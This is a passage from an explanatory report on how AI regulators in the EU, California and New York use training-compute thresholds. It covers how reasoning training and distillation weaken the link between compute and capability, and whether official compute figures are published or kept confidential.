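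The teacher might also be exempt if the developer never released it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research or development before placing them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap. The gap may be narrower than it looks, since the Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product. It is unclear whether training a smaller model counts as such a process.

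### Reasoning training and the link with capability

The thresholds are useful only if training compute gives some indication of what a model can do. Epoch AI argued in an essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind that newer training methods have weakened this link, which was fairly reliable when pre-training used nearly all the compute.

Reasoning training gives much larger gains for the same compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but the score on difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, which doesn't count as training compute.

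In another of Epoch AI's examples, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, but DeepSeek's published figures imply that it used less than 4% as many chip-hours. Epoch AI's estimate therefore looks about five times too high, which strengthens its argument.

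Training a model to imitate a larger one further weakens the link between training compute and capability. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early language model trained this way, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A compilation that lists only that 3%, and not the compute used to train the larger model, makes DistilBERT look remarkably efficient.

Google DeepMind has an interest in how regulators set thresholds, but the essay doesn't call for abolishing them. Epoch AI and its co-writers point out that companies know before training starts roughly how much compute they will use, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that the most capable models will probably still come from the largest budgets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* also accepts compute as a useful stand-in for capability until better measures are ready. A threshold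 can therefore help regulators choose which models to examine, but compute is a poor way to rank models' abilities, even when every figure is accurate.

The threshold may also be too low for this purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI already listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP that year.

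### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not require developers to disclose a model's training compute in their public reports. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later retraining, as Huxiu notes. Its main disclosure duties start only when a developer deploys a model, and the public reports must cover matters such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

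New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It was set to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not yet help anyone checking estimates in late 2026.

A framework published under SB 53 weakly suggests that the developer has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. But companies can publish such documents voluntarily, and a company-wide framework doesn't show which model passed the threshold. The Speculative entry of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have about a 28% chance of exceeding this higher threshold too.

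### Confidentiality or publication?

The Commission keeps developers' data confidential to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and public safety. A training compute figure has commercial value because a competitor could use it to estimate what the run cost. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $48 million, assuming H100s at 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. Confidentiality may also help the regulator get better numbers, since a developer that expects publication has more reason to choose the method that gives the most flattering total.

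On the other hand, competitors could learn little from the total about how to build the model. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and so does one with 250 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens. Publishing the totals would let researchers correct their estimates of growth rates and let the public see whether the Commission applies the threshold consistently.

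One compromise would be to publish only the order of magnitude, which national authorities can already request. That would narrow the range of a Speculative estimate from a factor of about a thousand to a factor of ten and still hide most of what a competitor would want to know.

But publication alone wouldn't make the figures accurate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what companies must disclose about their training data and what anyone verifies. The same problem could arise with compute. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of different measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. They also think companies that rent out chips could confirm a customer's usage without seeing its secrets.

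Existing public disclosures show that a legal duty can produce little useful information. AIAL found 39 summaries of training content in August 2026 but thought another 20 were missing, and it judged most of those it found too vague to be useful. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the official template for accepting broad ranges for dataset size. An exact token count would have been a valuable input for operation counting.

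### Has any official figure tested a compilation?

No regulator appears to have published a compute figure that could be used to check estimates independently. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator puts Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Meta had already published that number. The Commission's eight worked examples don't name the models and use the same formulas as Epoch AI.

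The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, don't seem to have filled the gaps in compute and cost estimates. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security, and another about copyright and missing summaries of training content. Answers to such requests are confidential anyway.

The most promising source is the list of models with systemic risk that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, subject to trade secret protection. The list could help check estimates even without compute figures. If Epoch AI had estimated a model's training compute at well below 10²⁵ FLOP and labelled the estimate Confident, but the Commission listed the model because of its compute, the estimate would probably be wrong. This check would work only if the Commission published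 its reason for listing each model, because it can also designate models for other reasons.

A model's absence from the list would be much weaker evidence. The developer might have persuaded the Commission that the model was safe enough, failed to notify it, or never offered the model in the EU.

Even if the Commission published exact figures, researchers would have to adjust them before comparing them with Epoch AI's, because the Commission would count the work of generating training data and Epoch AI would not. That work took about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case, so the two totals for such a model could differ noticeably even if both were correct.
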